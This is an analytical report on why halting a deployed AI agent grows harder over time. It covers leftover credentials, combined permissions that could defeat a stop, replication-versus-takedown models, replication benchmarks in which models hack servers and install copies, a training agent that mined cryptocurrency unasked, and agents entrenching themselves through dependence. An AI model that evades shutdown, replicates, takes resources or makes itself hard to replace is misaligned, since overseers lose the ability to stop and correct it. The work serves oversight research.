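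The formula also assumes that the company overlooks each credential independently, which is unlikely because credentials often come in groups, such as five tokens in the same script. Suppose the 40 credentials form eight groups of five, and the company has a 2% chance of overlooking each group. The chance of missing anything falls to 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15%, but each missed group leaves five credentials live, so the average number missed is still 0.8.

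Some credentials are also easier to miss than others. Suppose the chance of missing a credential is 0.5% for each of the 22 that staff gave the agent, 2% for each of the 12 it created, and 7.5% for each of the 6 it came across. The average across all 40 is still 2%, and the overall chance of missing at least one barely changes, at 56%. But the chance of missing at least one of the six that the agent came across is now 37%. Checking the administrator's list a second time would hardly help, because most of the risk comes from credentials that aren't on it.

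A missed credential doesn't always defeat the halt. A forgotten login to the empty test copy does no harm, and even a payment key matters only if a program that is still running uses it. The consequences are much greater if the missed credential can create others. The billing administrator role can, so a job that still holds it could issue new tokens while the company revokes the old ones.

### Can anyone prove that a right won't spread?

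Once an agent can create accounts and pass on rights, the company needs to know both what access the agent has now and what access could result from it. Computer scientists studied the second question long before language models existed and found that it has no general answer.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe a system's permissions as a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject, meaning a user or program that can act, and a column for each object, such as a file or database. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A small part of the billing company's matrix might look like this:

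| | Old database | New billing system | Nightly script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read | read, write | own |
| Sub-agent | read | read, write | |
| Clerk | read, write | read | |

The matrix changes only through fixed commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, adds or deletes rights, or creates or removes subjects and objects. One command might let the owner of a file allow someone else to read it:

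```
command allow_read(owner, other, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (other, file)
```

If the agent runs this command for the clerk and the nightly script, "read" appears in a cell that was empty. Harrison and colleagues call this a leak. The word doesn't imply wrongdoing, since any useful system has to let people share things. They call the system safe for a particular right if no sequence of commands, starting from the present matrix, could ever leak that right. The analyst first removes trusted subjects such as the administrator, because they could grant almost anything and the answer would then be uninformative.

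In a small system, an analyst can often settle the question by tracing the possible commands. Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can settle it for every system. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. The machine has a strip of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads and changes one cell at a time, and a current state that determines the head's next move. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state.

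Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any such machine:

1. Each cell on the strip becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself.
3. The subject at the head's position has one more right to itself, which stands for the machine's current state.
4. Each possible move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones.
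5. When the machine needs more strip, a command creates a new subject.

The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could predict every leak could therefore also predict whether any given Turing machine finishes, which is impossible.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) found two errors elsewhere in the Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman paper, but the impossibility result stands. They extended the result to a more intuitive definition of safety, in which a right leaks only if it reaches a cell that didn't contain it at the start. The original definition also counts deleting a right and then putting it back as a leak.

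The theorem rules out a single procedure that can decide safety for all systems, but an analyst may still be able to prove a particular system safe. If no command can create new subjects or objects, a general procedure does exist, though it may take impractically long. Researchers have also found fast procedures for some stricter sets of rules. A company can therefore make its own system easier to check by not letting the agent create accounts or pass on rights.

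A proof is also reliable only if the matrix matches the real system. In the table above, the clerk has no write access to the new billing system, but the nightly script contains a token that grants it. A clerk who can read the script can therefore copy the token and write to the system. An analyst who left out this way of gaining access could produce a safety proof that doesn't apply to the real system.

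### When permissions combine

By the eighth month, the billing agent works alongside its own sub-agents and perhaps other departments' agents. The security team might review each one separately and conclude that none could undo a halt. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) shows how the agents could still undo a halt together, even if that conclusion is correct for each one.

Sahoo and Shenk imagine a government that has lawfully stopped a high-risk AI workload. Five agents run the computing infrastructure, with separate responsibilities for planning, scheduling, cyber defence, identity checks and keeping services available. Each has a few permissions that it can use only under set conditions. Sahoo and Shenk ask which groups of agents could restart the workload using only their permitted actions.

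Five agents can form 31 groups, counting single agents as groups of one. From the model's normal starting point, no single agent can defeat the stop, but 10 of the 31 groups can. The smallest of these are one pair and one group of three. Eight of the 10 groups contain the pair, and the other two contain the group of three.

Sahoo and Shenk worked this model out by hand. They ran no code and tested no language models, and their agents follow fixed rules without learning or planning. The result shows what one invented set of permissions would allow, but not how often real companies have such combinations of permissions or whether real agents would use them.

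Splitting the permissions among five agents does not change the danger. In the model, an action depends on the state of the system and not on who performs it, so one agent with all the permissions could do exactly what the five can do together. But the split makes the problem harder to notice, because each reviewer sees only one part. The same happens with four emergency powers in the model, each approved by a different office. No single power allows the stop to fail, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations do. The billing company's administrators are in a similar position when each approves one sensible request.

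Time matters because the results of earlier actions persist. In the basic model, agents' actions only add facts to the system, such as a record that a workload is critical, so a condition that has been met stays met. Any sequence of actions that could defeat the stop earlier will still work later, and the agents can skip steps whose results already exist. The number of further permissions they need can therefore fall but can't rise. From the normal starting point, defeating the stop takes at least three permissions. Once the right results are in place, it takes only the permission to restart services, and the agent responsible for keeping services available can do it alone, even though a review of that agent from the normal starting point would have found nothing wrong.

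Outside the model, some facts do stop being true. Staff close accounts, tokens expire, and deleting a server deletes the files on it. The argument applies only to what persists, so withdrawing old access matters even when no agent is misusing it. The token in the billing agent's nightly script is a leftover of this kind. In the fifth week, the agent needed an administrator's approval to write to the new billing system. In the eighth month, if the token still works, the agent can still write to that system even after the administrator has taken the role back.

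## What do computing power, money and copies add to an agent's ability to keep running?

Only a running program can use a leftover token. To run, the program needs a machine, a way to pay for it, and usually a record of its progress. By the eighth month, the billing company has raised the agent's budget and allowed it to use more sub-agents and start its own servers.

### What each resource changes

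An agent's budget determines how long it can keep running before someone has to approve more money. Suppose a company keeps a prepaid balance of $3,000 with the model provider and the agent spends $10 an hour. If the finance department stops topping up the balance, the agent can still run for 300 hours, or twelve and a half days.

If an agent has permission to start new machines, shutting down its server may not be enough to stop it. Cloud operators offer software that automatically replaces failed servers, and an agent told to make the nightly tests reliable might sensibly switch it on. The software treats a deliberate shutdown like a crash, so when a technician turns off the server at 10 p.m., a replacement is running a few minutes later. This is a passive failure, since the agent switched on the software weeks earlier for a reason unrelated to the shutdown.

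Stored state is the data that lets work resume, such as the agent's notes, a list of customers still to move, or a saved image of a server. A replacement server with no stored state has to start again from the project brief, while one that loads an hourly snapshot loses at most an hour's work. The company also benefits from the snapshot, because it makes a halt easier to reverse.

Each running copy of an agent is one more thing an operator has to stop. Suppose an agent has twelve sub-agents and the operator stops all but one. If sub-agents can't start others, only that one keeps running, but if it can start others, it may bring back the other eleven.

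A copy of the billing agent is a second instance of the agent program with the same notes and credentials. It takes up little space because the model stays on the provider's servers, but if the provider closes the company's account, every copy that uses the account stops getting answers. A copy that carries its own model doesn't depend on the account. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares ways a language model could reproduce and finds that copying the model's file takes little computing and produces an exact copy. Training a new model on the old one's output takes days of computing even for a very small model, and transfers only part of the old model's knowledge. Copying the file is therefore the realistic method, but an agent that reaches its model over the internet, as the billing agent does, has no access to the file.

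### Inside and outside the company's accounts

In the eighth month, the billing agent runs six servers, all in the company's own cloud account. The company can stop every machine in the account, including any that nobody has listed, by suspending the account, but this also stops everything else in it. The company has no similar way to cancel every password at once.

The company has less power over machines elsewhere.

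| Where the machine runs | Example | How the company can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own cloud account | Six test servers | Suspend the account |
| An account at another firm, in the company's name | A testing service the agent signed up for | Close the account, once somebody knows it exists |
| An account the company has no claim to | A server rented with money the agent earned | Persuade the operator to act |

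*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for agents that deal with one another. When one organisation governs every agent, it can act alone. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each gives up some of its freedom to act alone. The open internet has no central authority, so controls there depend on public infrastructure and collective action. The paper advises organisations to identify in advance where their own control ends.

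An agent can cross these lines without earning money or breaking any rule. The testing service in the table might offer a free trial, and signing up may be the fastest way to finish a task. The company could close the account with one email, but only if it learns from the agent's notes or an invoice that the account exists.

### Four levels of self-sufficiency

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider how far an agent could operate outside its owner's control. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that can pay for and extend its own operation without ongoing human involvement, and describe four levels leading to that point.

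| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing that a sponsor supplies | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | Shutting down the machine or account it runs on |
| 3. Replicating | Start copies on new machines and pass on its keys and memory | Taking copies down faster than they start |
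| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change | Action by several organisations together |

Stopping a billing agent that has 40 credentials and jobs on other firms' servers is harder than Qu and colleagues suggest when they call stopping an agent at level 1 trivial. The company does pay for everything, though, and can stop paying.

To reach level 2, an agent's expected revenue R has to cover its running costs:

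E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

There is little evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their costs, including the cost of running the model and of failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model developer's estimate that running an agent costs about $1 an hour, or $168 for a full week. If both figures applied to the same agent, it would have about $32 left for servers, tools, fees and mistakes. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, leading agents completed only about 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Agents have improved since then, and Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable only some of the time, in some narrow line of work.

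An agent doesn't have to reach the levels in this order. The billing agent earns nothing, but it can already start new servers and load its notes onto them, because the company pays the bill. It has part of the persistence of level 3 with the funding of level 1. As long as all its machines depend on the company's money, cutting off that money will eventually stop them, though a prepaid balance delays this.

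Qu and colleagues reject the argument that cloud companies and governments will prevent self-sovereign agents, on the grounds that central control affects how common such agents are and not whether they can exist. But for a company trying to stop one particular agent, the strength of that control matters a great deal, because it helps determine how fast copies disappear. Qu and colleagues express this as a race. An agent's persistence becomes practical when copies start faster than anyone takes them down:

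λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

### The race between copying and takedown

The birth-and-death process, a standard model from population biology, shows what this condition implies. Suppose each running copy starts new copies at an average rate of λ per day and is taken down at an average rate of μ per day. These events happen at random and independently for each copy.

Let q be the chance that a line descended from one copy eventually dies out. The next event is a takedown with probability μ/(λ + μ), and then the line is gone. Otherwise the copy starts another, and the line dies out only if the descendants of both do, which has probability q². So:

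q = μ/(λ + μ) + λ/(λ + μ) × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = μ/λ. The chance that the line dies out is μ/λ if λ is greater than μ, and 1 otherwise. A line that begins with n copies dies out only if all n branches do, so when λ is greater than μ, its chance of dying out is (μ/λ)ⁿ.

With two new copies per running copy per day, the results are:

| Average time to takedown | Dies out from 1 copy | Dies out from 5 copies |
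|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 10% | 0.001% |
| 1 day | 50% | 3% |
| 16 hours | 75% | 24% |
| 12 hours | 100% | 100% |

Even if an agent's copies multiply faster than a company can take them down, they may all be removed by chance. If each takedown takes one day, a single copy has an even chance of being caught before it has spread far. Once there are five copies, chance is very unlikely to eliminate them all. A company therefore benefits greatly from acting while only one copy exists, and it can be certain of eventually eliminating every copy if takedown takes less time than copying.

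A quota, meaning a fixed maximum number of copies, changes the result in a different way. With a quota of K, growth stops at K copies, and sooner or later a run of takedowns removes them all. Starting from one copy, the average time until this happens is:

(1/μ) × Σ (λ/μ)^(j − 1) / j, added up from j = 1 to K

| Quota | Average time to die out, 1-day takedown | Average time to die out, 12-hour takedown |
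|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | 3.3 days | 22 hours |
| 5 copies | 8.5 days | 1.1 days |
| 10 copies | 119 days | 1.5 days |
| 20 copies | 152 years | 1.8 days |

If takedowns take a day, a line of copies lasts about a week under a quota of 5. Raising the quota to 20 makes about half the lines effectively permanent, which brings the average to 152 years, while the other half still die out early. If takedowns take twelve hours, the quota hardly matters. A tight quota can therefore make up for a slow response, which is useful to a company that has nobody watching at night. Spending limits have a similar effect, since each copy costs money.

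A quota on the company's cloud account doesn't count machines elsewhere, and it does little good if the agent has permission to raise it.

The model leaves out actions that stop many copies at once. If twelve copies depend on one model account, closing it stops all twelve, however fast they were multiplying. Qu and colleagues note a similar weakness in agents that share one wallet, because whoever controls the wallet can withdraw the money. The model also assumes constant rates. Hintze points out that exact copies don't evolve, so copying alone wouldn't make later generations harder to catch. But an agent at level 4 could change its own behaviour in response to takedowns, which would alter both rates.

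### What replication tests have measured

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining a model's files, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

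AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks scores on 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI also cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could copy itself in reality or would try to.

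RepliBench scores each step separately, so a model can do well without ever producing a working copy. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in more than 1,000 runs. They instructed agents to break into a server the researchers had set up and install a complete, working AI agent on it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Released | Success when the model didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
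|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves in these runs. The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead, because their own files stay with their developers. Their scores therefore measure how well they can install another model. Anyone can download the Qwen models, and the smaller one runs on a single data-centre processor that rents for one to two dollars an hour. Later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, would probably score higher than any in the table.

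Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, an agent line limited to one attempt per step would complete all three steps about once in a thousand tries, but agents can make more than one attempt. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received one instruction and spread from a machine in Canada to three more in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human involvement.

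The researchers made the first part of the task easy. The agent already knew the servers' addresses, and each server had one simple weakness, no defences and the right kind of processor. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they didn't test it.

Whether the line of copies is likely to survive depends on that missing number. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and the paper cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If every copy took an hour to make and ten days to remove, λ would be 24 a day and μ would be 0.1, and the chance of dying out would be 1 in 240. But if an agent needed 20 days on average to find each suitable machine, λ would be at most 0.05, and the line would be certain to die out.

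Hintze expects companies to notice if a current large model spread, because running one takes so much computing power. Air and colleagues agree that large transfers and busy processors leave traces, but point out that both are routine at firms that work with AI. The billing company would probably notice a 119-gigabyte file arriving on a finance server, but a firm that trains models might not notice a file that size.

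### Which obstacles remain?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 with the backing of more than 30 countries, named two obstacles that hinder AI systems from continuing to run despite efforts to stop them. Models couldn't reliably complete key steps of replicating themselves, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require. Agents also couldn't operate for long on their own, because they failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and adapted poorly to surprises. The report's chart of replication scores covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were already old when the report came out.

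Newer results have made much of the second point out of date. The report estimated that agents' time horizons doubled every seven months on average, but those of the leading models have since doubled every four months, and long-running agents are now on general sale. The report also described a laboratory test in which a model copied files that it had only been told were its own. Three months later, Air and colleagues got models to copy their own actual files and run the copies.

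Starting to run without permission is easier for an agent than continuing to run for a long time while people try to stop it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, evaluators had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR judged that surviving a high-priority shutdown effort was well beyond anything the agents in its 44 cases had shown. METR expected the robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, so this judgement may no longer hold for the models of late 2026.

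Identity checks still hinder an agent trying to rent a machine in its own name, though less than the February report suggests. RepliBench tests whether models can pass simplified identity checks, and models scored best in the areas of money and computing power. Qu and colleagues add that some services now accept payment from software without a verified person behind it. The agents in the Palisade tests never faced an identity check because they took over machines that somebody else had already paid for.

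The billing agent doesn't face an identity check either. The company proved its identity when it opened the cloud account, and an agent with permission to start servers there can do so under that account. For a deployed agent, the decision that matters is therefore whether the company grants that permission.

According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists autonomous replication among the warning signs that researchers should track.

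### Agents that took computing power unasked

In all these tests, the agent was told to copy itself or given a task that called for copying. The best-documented case of an agent taking computing power without being asked happened during training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team connected to the Chinese company Alibaba trained an agent called ROME by rewarding it for completing tasks with software tools. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

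The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals, so the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic occurred during episodes when the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself. It had used some of the training processors to mine cryptocurrency and, in another episode, had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote access. Nobody had asked the agent to do either, and its tasks didn't require them.

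The paper calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training, which suggests that the agent took resources because they were useful for something else. The logs show what the agent did, but they don't establish that it had this purpose. Mining did nothing for the assigned tasks, and a model trained on a lot of text about mining on rented servers might reproduce the pattern without any further aim. Axios, in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), reports that the researchers tightened restrictions and changed the training in response.

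ROME diverted processors that the team had already paid for and could switch off, rather than acquiring new machines, so it stayed at what Qu and colleagues call level 1. The outside connection is more worrying because it reached beyond the accounts the team controlled.

Evidence that agents copy themselves unasked is weaker. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as scores rose from 5% to 60%. They also cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they controlled a group of servers and came under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a similar test in which an automated process keeps shutting down an agent's services. Such pressure resembles ordinary work, where an agent responsible for keeping a service available has a reason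 to start more copies when some disappear, whether because of a fault or an order to stop.

ROME's mining was discovered through a firewall. A company might catch similar behaviour on its cloud bill, but this gets harder as the agent's budget grows. If the billing agent spends $500 a month, an unexplained $300 is obvious. In the eighth month, when testing costs $30,000 a month and varies by several thousand, nobody in the finance department is likely to ask about an extra $300.

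## Why does dependence on an agent's work make people slower to stop it?

An agent's access and resources affect whether an order to stop takes effect. Dependence matters earlier, when someone is deciding whether to give that order. In the eighth month, the billing company's finance director has the same authority over the agent as on day 1, but halting it would now stop the invoices. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. This dependence protects the agent from being stopped, even if the agent does nothing to create it.

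### How much evidence justifies a halt?

Suppose the finance director suspects that the agent is corrupting customer records. If the suspicion is right and the agent carries on, the harm will cost H. If the probability that it is right is p, letting the agent continue costs pH on average. A halt costs S, the stopping cost, whether or not the suspicion is right. A director who wants to minimise costs should therefore stop the agent only when:

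p > S/H

If the potential harm, H, is $10 million and the cost of stopping the agent, S, is $50,000, a probability of harm above 0.5% justifies a halt. If S rises to $3 million, the threshold rises to 30%. A 10% chance of corrupted records would therefore justify stopping the agent in the first case but not in the second, even though the director is equally careful in both.

The example holds H fixed, but H also grows during a project as the agent gains access. An agent that can't yet write to customers or move payments can't do $10 million of damage. If S and H grew at the same rate, the threshold wouldn't change. The problem is probably worst late in a project. By then the agent already has access to every customer, so H has stopped growing, but S keeps rising as staff move on.

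The formula also assumes that a halt prevents all the harm. If the company expects a halt to prevent only half of it, perhaps because it might miss a credential and leave part of the agent running, the threshold doubles from 30% to 60%. The company therefore has less reason to try to stop an agent that is hard to stop completely.

### Where the stopping cost comes from

Here is one way the billing company's stopping cost could grow from $50,000 to $3 million:

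| Source of the cost | Month 2 | Month 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what only the agent knows | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| Getting people to do the work again | $0 | $600,000 |
| Repairing systems that rely on the agent's output | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Dealing with half-finished changes | $30,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $3,000,000 |

The first row includes the 2,000 accounts with manual corrections. The agent's notes may record only the amount of each correction, not the agent's reason for making it. The second row covers the five clerks, who have taken other jobs, are out of practice with the old system and have never used the new one.

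Dependence (the third row) grows because other people build on systems that work. The finance department now uses the agent's nightly totals in its monthly report, and the call centre uses the agent's summaries to answer customers. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes a similar process in software companies, which fit their tools, tests and staff skills to one AI model or agent framework until switching becomes unattractive.

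Half-finished changes are the largest cost, and the one that varies most over time. In the middle of a batch, thousands of customers may have records in both systems and receive two invoices or none. Between batches, this cost might drop to $100,000, which would lower the total to $1.6 million and the threshold to 16%. So the director may have good reason to wait a day for a batch to finish, as long as another day's work can't do much damage.

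The table leaves out the money the company has already spent on the migration, because that money is gone whether or not the agent stops. A director who kept the agent running to justify that spending would be making a mistake. The late invoices are different because a halt would cause them.

In practice, the director doesn't have such a table. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources about software that teams no longer understand. According to these accounts, working code and passing tests hide the loss of understanding until someone has to change the code or deal with a failure. A company may therefore discover its stopping cost only when it tries to stop the agent.

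### When caution becomes a trap

A high threshold can be reasonable. If a halt costs $3 million, ordering one on a 5% suspicion means spending that much to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. Customers would bear some of that cost, because they would have to deal with missing or wrong invoices. In the eighth month, the director may be right to hesitate, and any mistake probably happened earlier.

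Suppose three of the five clerks have moved to other jobs by the end of the fourth month. Moving the last two would save $10,000 a month, or $50,000 over the rest of the project. But nobody would be left to send invoices through the old system, so the cost of stopping would rise from $400,000 to $1 million, and the threshold from 4% to 10%.

This loss of flexibility can cost more than moving the clerks saves. Suppose the director has a 20% chance of later seeing an 8% risk of the $10 million harm. With the two clerks in place, the director would halt the agent at a cost of $400,000. Without them, the director would let it continue, at an expected cost of $800,000. Moving the clerks saves $50,000, but it adds $400,000 to the expected loss in one case out of five, or $80,000 on average.

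The manager who moves the clerks sees the $50,000 in the department's budget, but no budget includes the $80,000, because it is the cost of a worse choice that someone else may face months later. Several such decisions can each look sensible but together leave the company unable to afford a halt.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes the same trap on a larger scale. At first, each person who delegates work to AI gets equally good results with less effort. As more people delegate, errors spread and fewer people can still spot them. The model is theoretical and doesn't show how often this happens.

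The calculation can also go wrong if the company counts only its own losses. If $8 million of the $10 million harm would fall on customers who never get compensation, the company counts H as only $2 million. With S at $3 million, the threshold is 150%, so the company wouldn't stop the agent even if it were certain of the harm.

The company also has to keep the agent off after a halt. Kim, in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, calls people's capacity to do this "reactivation resistance" and argues that it may weaken as they get used to a system. The remaining cost of keeping the agent off also matters. Suppose the $3 million builds up evenly over the 30 days the company needs to restore manual billing. After 20 days, the company has already lost $2 million, and the remaining $1 million is worth paying if p is above 10%, so keeping the agent off has become easier to justify. But if customers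 start leaving after a second missed invoice, the remaining cost may be higher than it was on the first day, which would increase the pressure to restart.

### Power and dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship rather than to a person. In his theory, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B cares about what A provides and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

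The billing company grew more dependent on the agent mainly because it lost its other way of sending invoices. Invoices were as important on day 1 as in the eighth month, but on day 1 the clerks could still send them.

Emerson treats power as a potential that exists even when nobody uses it, which fits an agent that has never objected to anything. But Emerson also says power becomes visible only when the stronger side demands something the other side doesn't want, and the billing agent demands nothing. The director hesitates to stop the agent because of the missing invoices, so the agent benefits from the company's dependence without exercising power over anyone.

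The agent also depends on the company for money and servers. In Emerson's theory, one side's dependence doesn't cancel out the other's. The company can cut off the agent, but it would still lose the work it depends on.

Emerson describes four ways to make an unequal relationship more equal. The weaker side can care less about what it receives or find another source, and a company that depends on an agent can do both. The weaker side can also give the stronger side more reason to value the relationship, or take away its alternatives, as workers do when they form a union. These last two could work on the agent's supplier, which wants revenue and has other customers, but they make little sense for the agent itself.

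People can also adapt to an unequal relationship without changing it, which Emerson calls "cost reduction". The billing company might at first insist on an explanation for every correction, then later decide it doesn't need one. The company becomes more comfortable with the arrangement but depends on the agent as much as before.

### How alternatives disappear

A buyer with many possible suppliers can end up with few. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) attributes this mainly to investment in assets that lose value outside one relationship. Some of these assets are specialised from the start, while others become so as people learn on the job. Many firms may be able to compete for the first contract, but by the time it comes up for renewal, the current supplier may know things that no competitor does.

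The billing company could have chosen among many agents on day 1, but by the eighth month only one has worked on its accounts. The comparison with a human supplier is imperfect, because a clerk's experience leaves with the clerk, whereas the agent's memory is a folder of files that the company can hand to a replacement. How closely this knowledge is tied to the agent depends on how much of it the agent wrote down and whether anyone else can use those notes. One practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that whatever an AI coding session doesn't save is "simply gone" when the session ends.

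AI may also make switching cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when switching costs come from the labour of moving data and testing connections, they disappear once agents can do that work. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) adds that several AI providers offer similar capabilities and that a company can take its own code with it when it switches. Both papers make economic arguments and don't measure what companies pay to switch.

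These arguments apply to replacing one agent with another. They apply less to a company that no longer trusts any agent with payments, or that has found a flaw shared by several providers' models. The billing company's stopping cost therefore depends on whether it replaces the agent or does without agents. If replacing the agent costs $500,000 and doing without agents costs $3 million, the thresholds are 5% and 30%, respectively.

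Williamson notes that companies can choose to make an asset less specialised, usually by giving up some performance. The billing company could require the agent to use standard file formats and the new system's built-in tools. The migration might take longer, but another agent or a contractor could take over more easily.

### Managers who make themselves hard to replace

In the examples so far, dependence is a side effect of useful work. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, studied people who create it on purpose. Their examples include a secretary who keeps files in a way nobody else can easily figure out and a plant manager who is always in the middle of a project that only he can finish.

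In their model, managers invest the company's money in assets that are worth more under their own management than under anyone else's. Suppose an investment of I brings in a × 2√I, where a is the manager's ability. The current manager's ability is 2, and the best replacement's is 1.5. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's assumptions.

| Investment | Firm's value under the current manager | Current manager's advantage over the replacement |
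|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 |

The firm's value is its income minus the investment. The manager's advantage is the difference between the incomes the two managers would bring in, because once the company has made the investment, its cost is the same under either.

Increasing the investment from 1 to 4 benefits both the firm and the manager, but increasing it from 4 to 9 makes the firm poorer and the manager harder to replace. Shleifer and Vishny show that managers who own little of the firm will invest more than is best for it, because a bigger advantage over possible replacements lets them bargain for higher pay or more freedom.

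This works even if the board ignores what the investment cost, because the current manager is the best one for the assets the firm now has. But the investment has to be hard to reverse. Hiring extra workers, for example, offers the manager little protection because a new manager can dismiss them.

A billing agent could make similar choices. Converting 60,000 customer records into a format that only its own scripts can read would protect it far more than extra servers, which the company can cancel. Like these managers, the agent also spends the company's money and gets its work approved by staff before they understand the consequences.

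The comparison is weaker for motives, because managers want pay and job security and an agent receives neither. But Shleifer and Vishny assume only that managers can better pursue their aims, whatever those are, if they are hard to replace. This could also be true of an agent trying to finish its migration.

### Entrenched or merely useful?

The company's growing dependence on an agent doesn't show whether the agent is entrenching itself. In the table above, the manager's advantage grows in both steps, including the one that benefits the firm. Shleifer and Vishny think most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for shareholders.

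Cases where usefulness and entrenchment lead to different choices are more revealing. Suppose the agent can store its corrections in the billing system's standard notes field or in a private file, with the same effort. Choosing the private file once may be an accident. If the agent keeps making choices that are worse for the company and make its work harder for others to take over, entrenchment becomes a more likely explanation.

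The company could also give the agent's notes to a different agent, or to a clerk, and measure how long they take to complete a billing run. This would show how hard the agent is to replace, but it wouldn't explain why.

A test for motive would have to vary whether the agent expects to be replaced. The company could run several copies of the agent on the same practice task and tell half of them that another agent will take over next week. A helpful agent should respond by writing fuller notes. Worse notes would suggest that the agent was protecting its position. If its code is complicated only out of habit, the code should be about the same in both groups. An agent that recognised the test might behave differently in real work, so a good result would be only weak reassurance.

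Even a clear pattern might come from the supplier's choices rather than the model's goals. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* notes that software vendors are adding AI features that make leaving more expensive. A vendor likewise has an ordinary commercial reason to store an agent's memory in a proprietary format.

### Is there code that only agents understand?

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well people understand code that AI helped them produce. The 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, wrote one short program by themselves and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both programs, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find them.

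| Code | Errors found | Time per error, after statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

For tasks this small, the chatbot saved time overall, cutting the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15 while adding only half a minute to the search for errors. But these participants had to write prompts and fit the answers into their programs. If nobody at the billing company reads the agent's scripts, its staff are closer to the last row. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 54 students in which those who built a website with a coding agent knew much less about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

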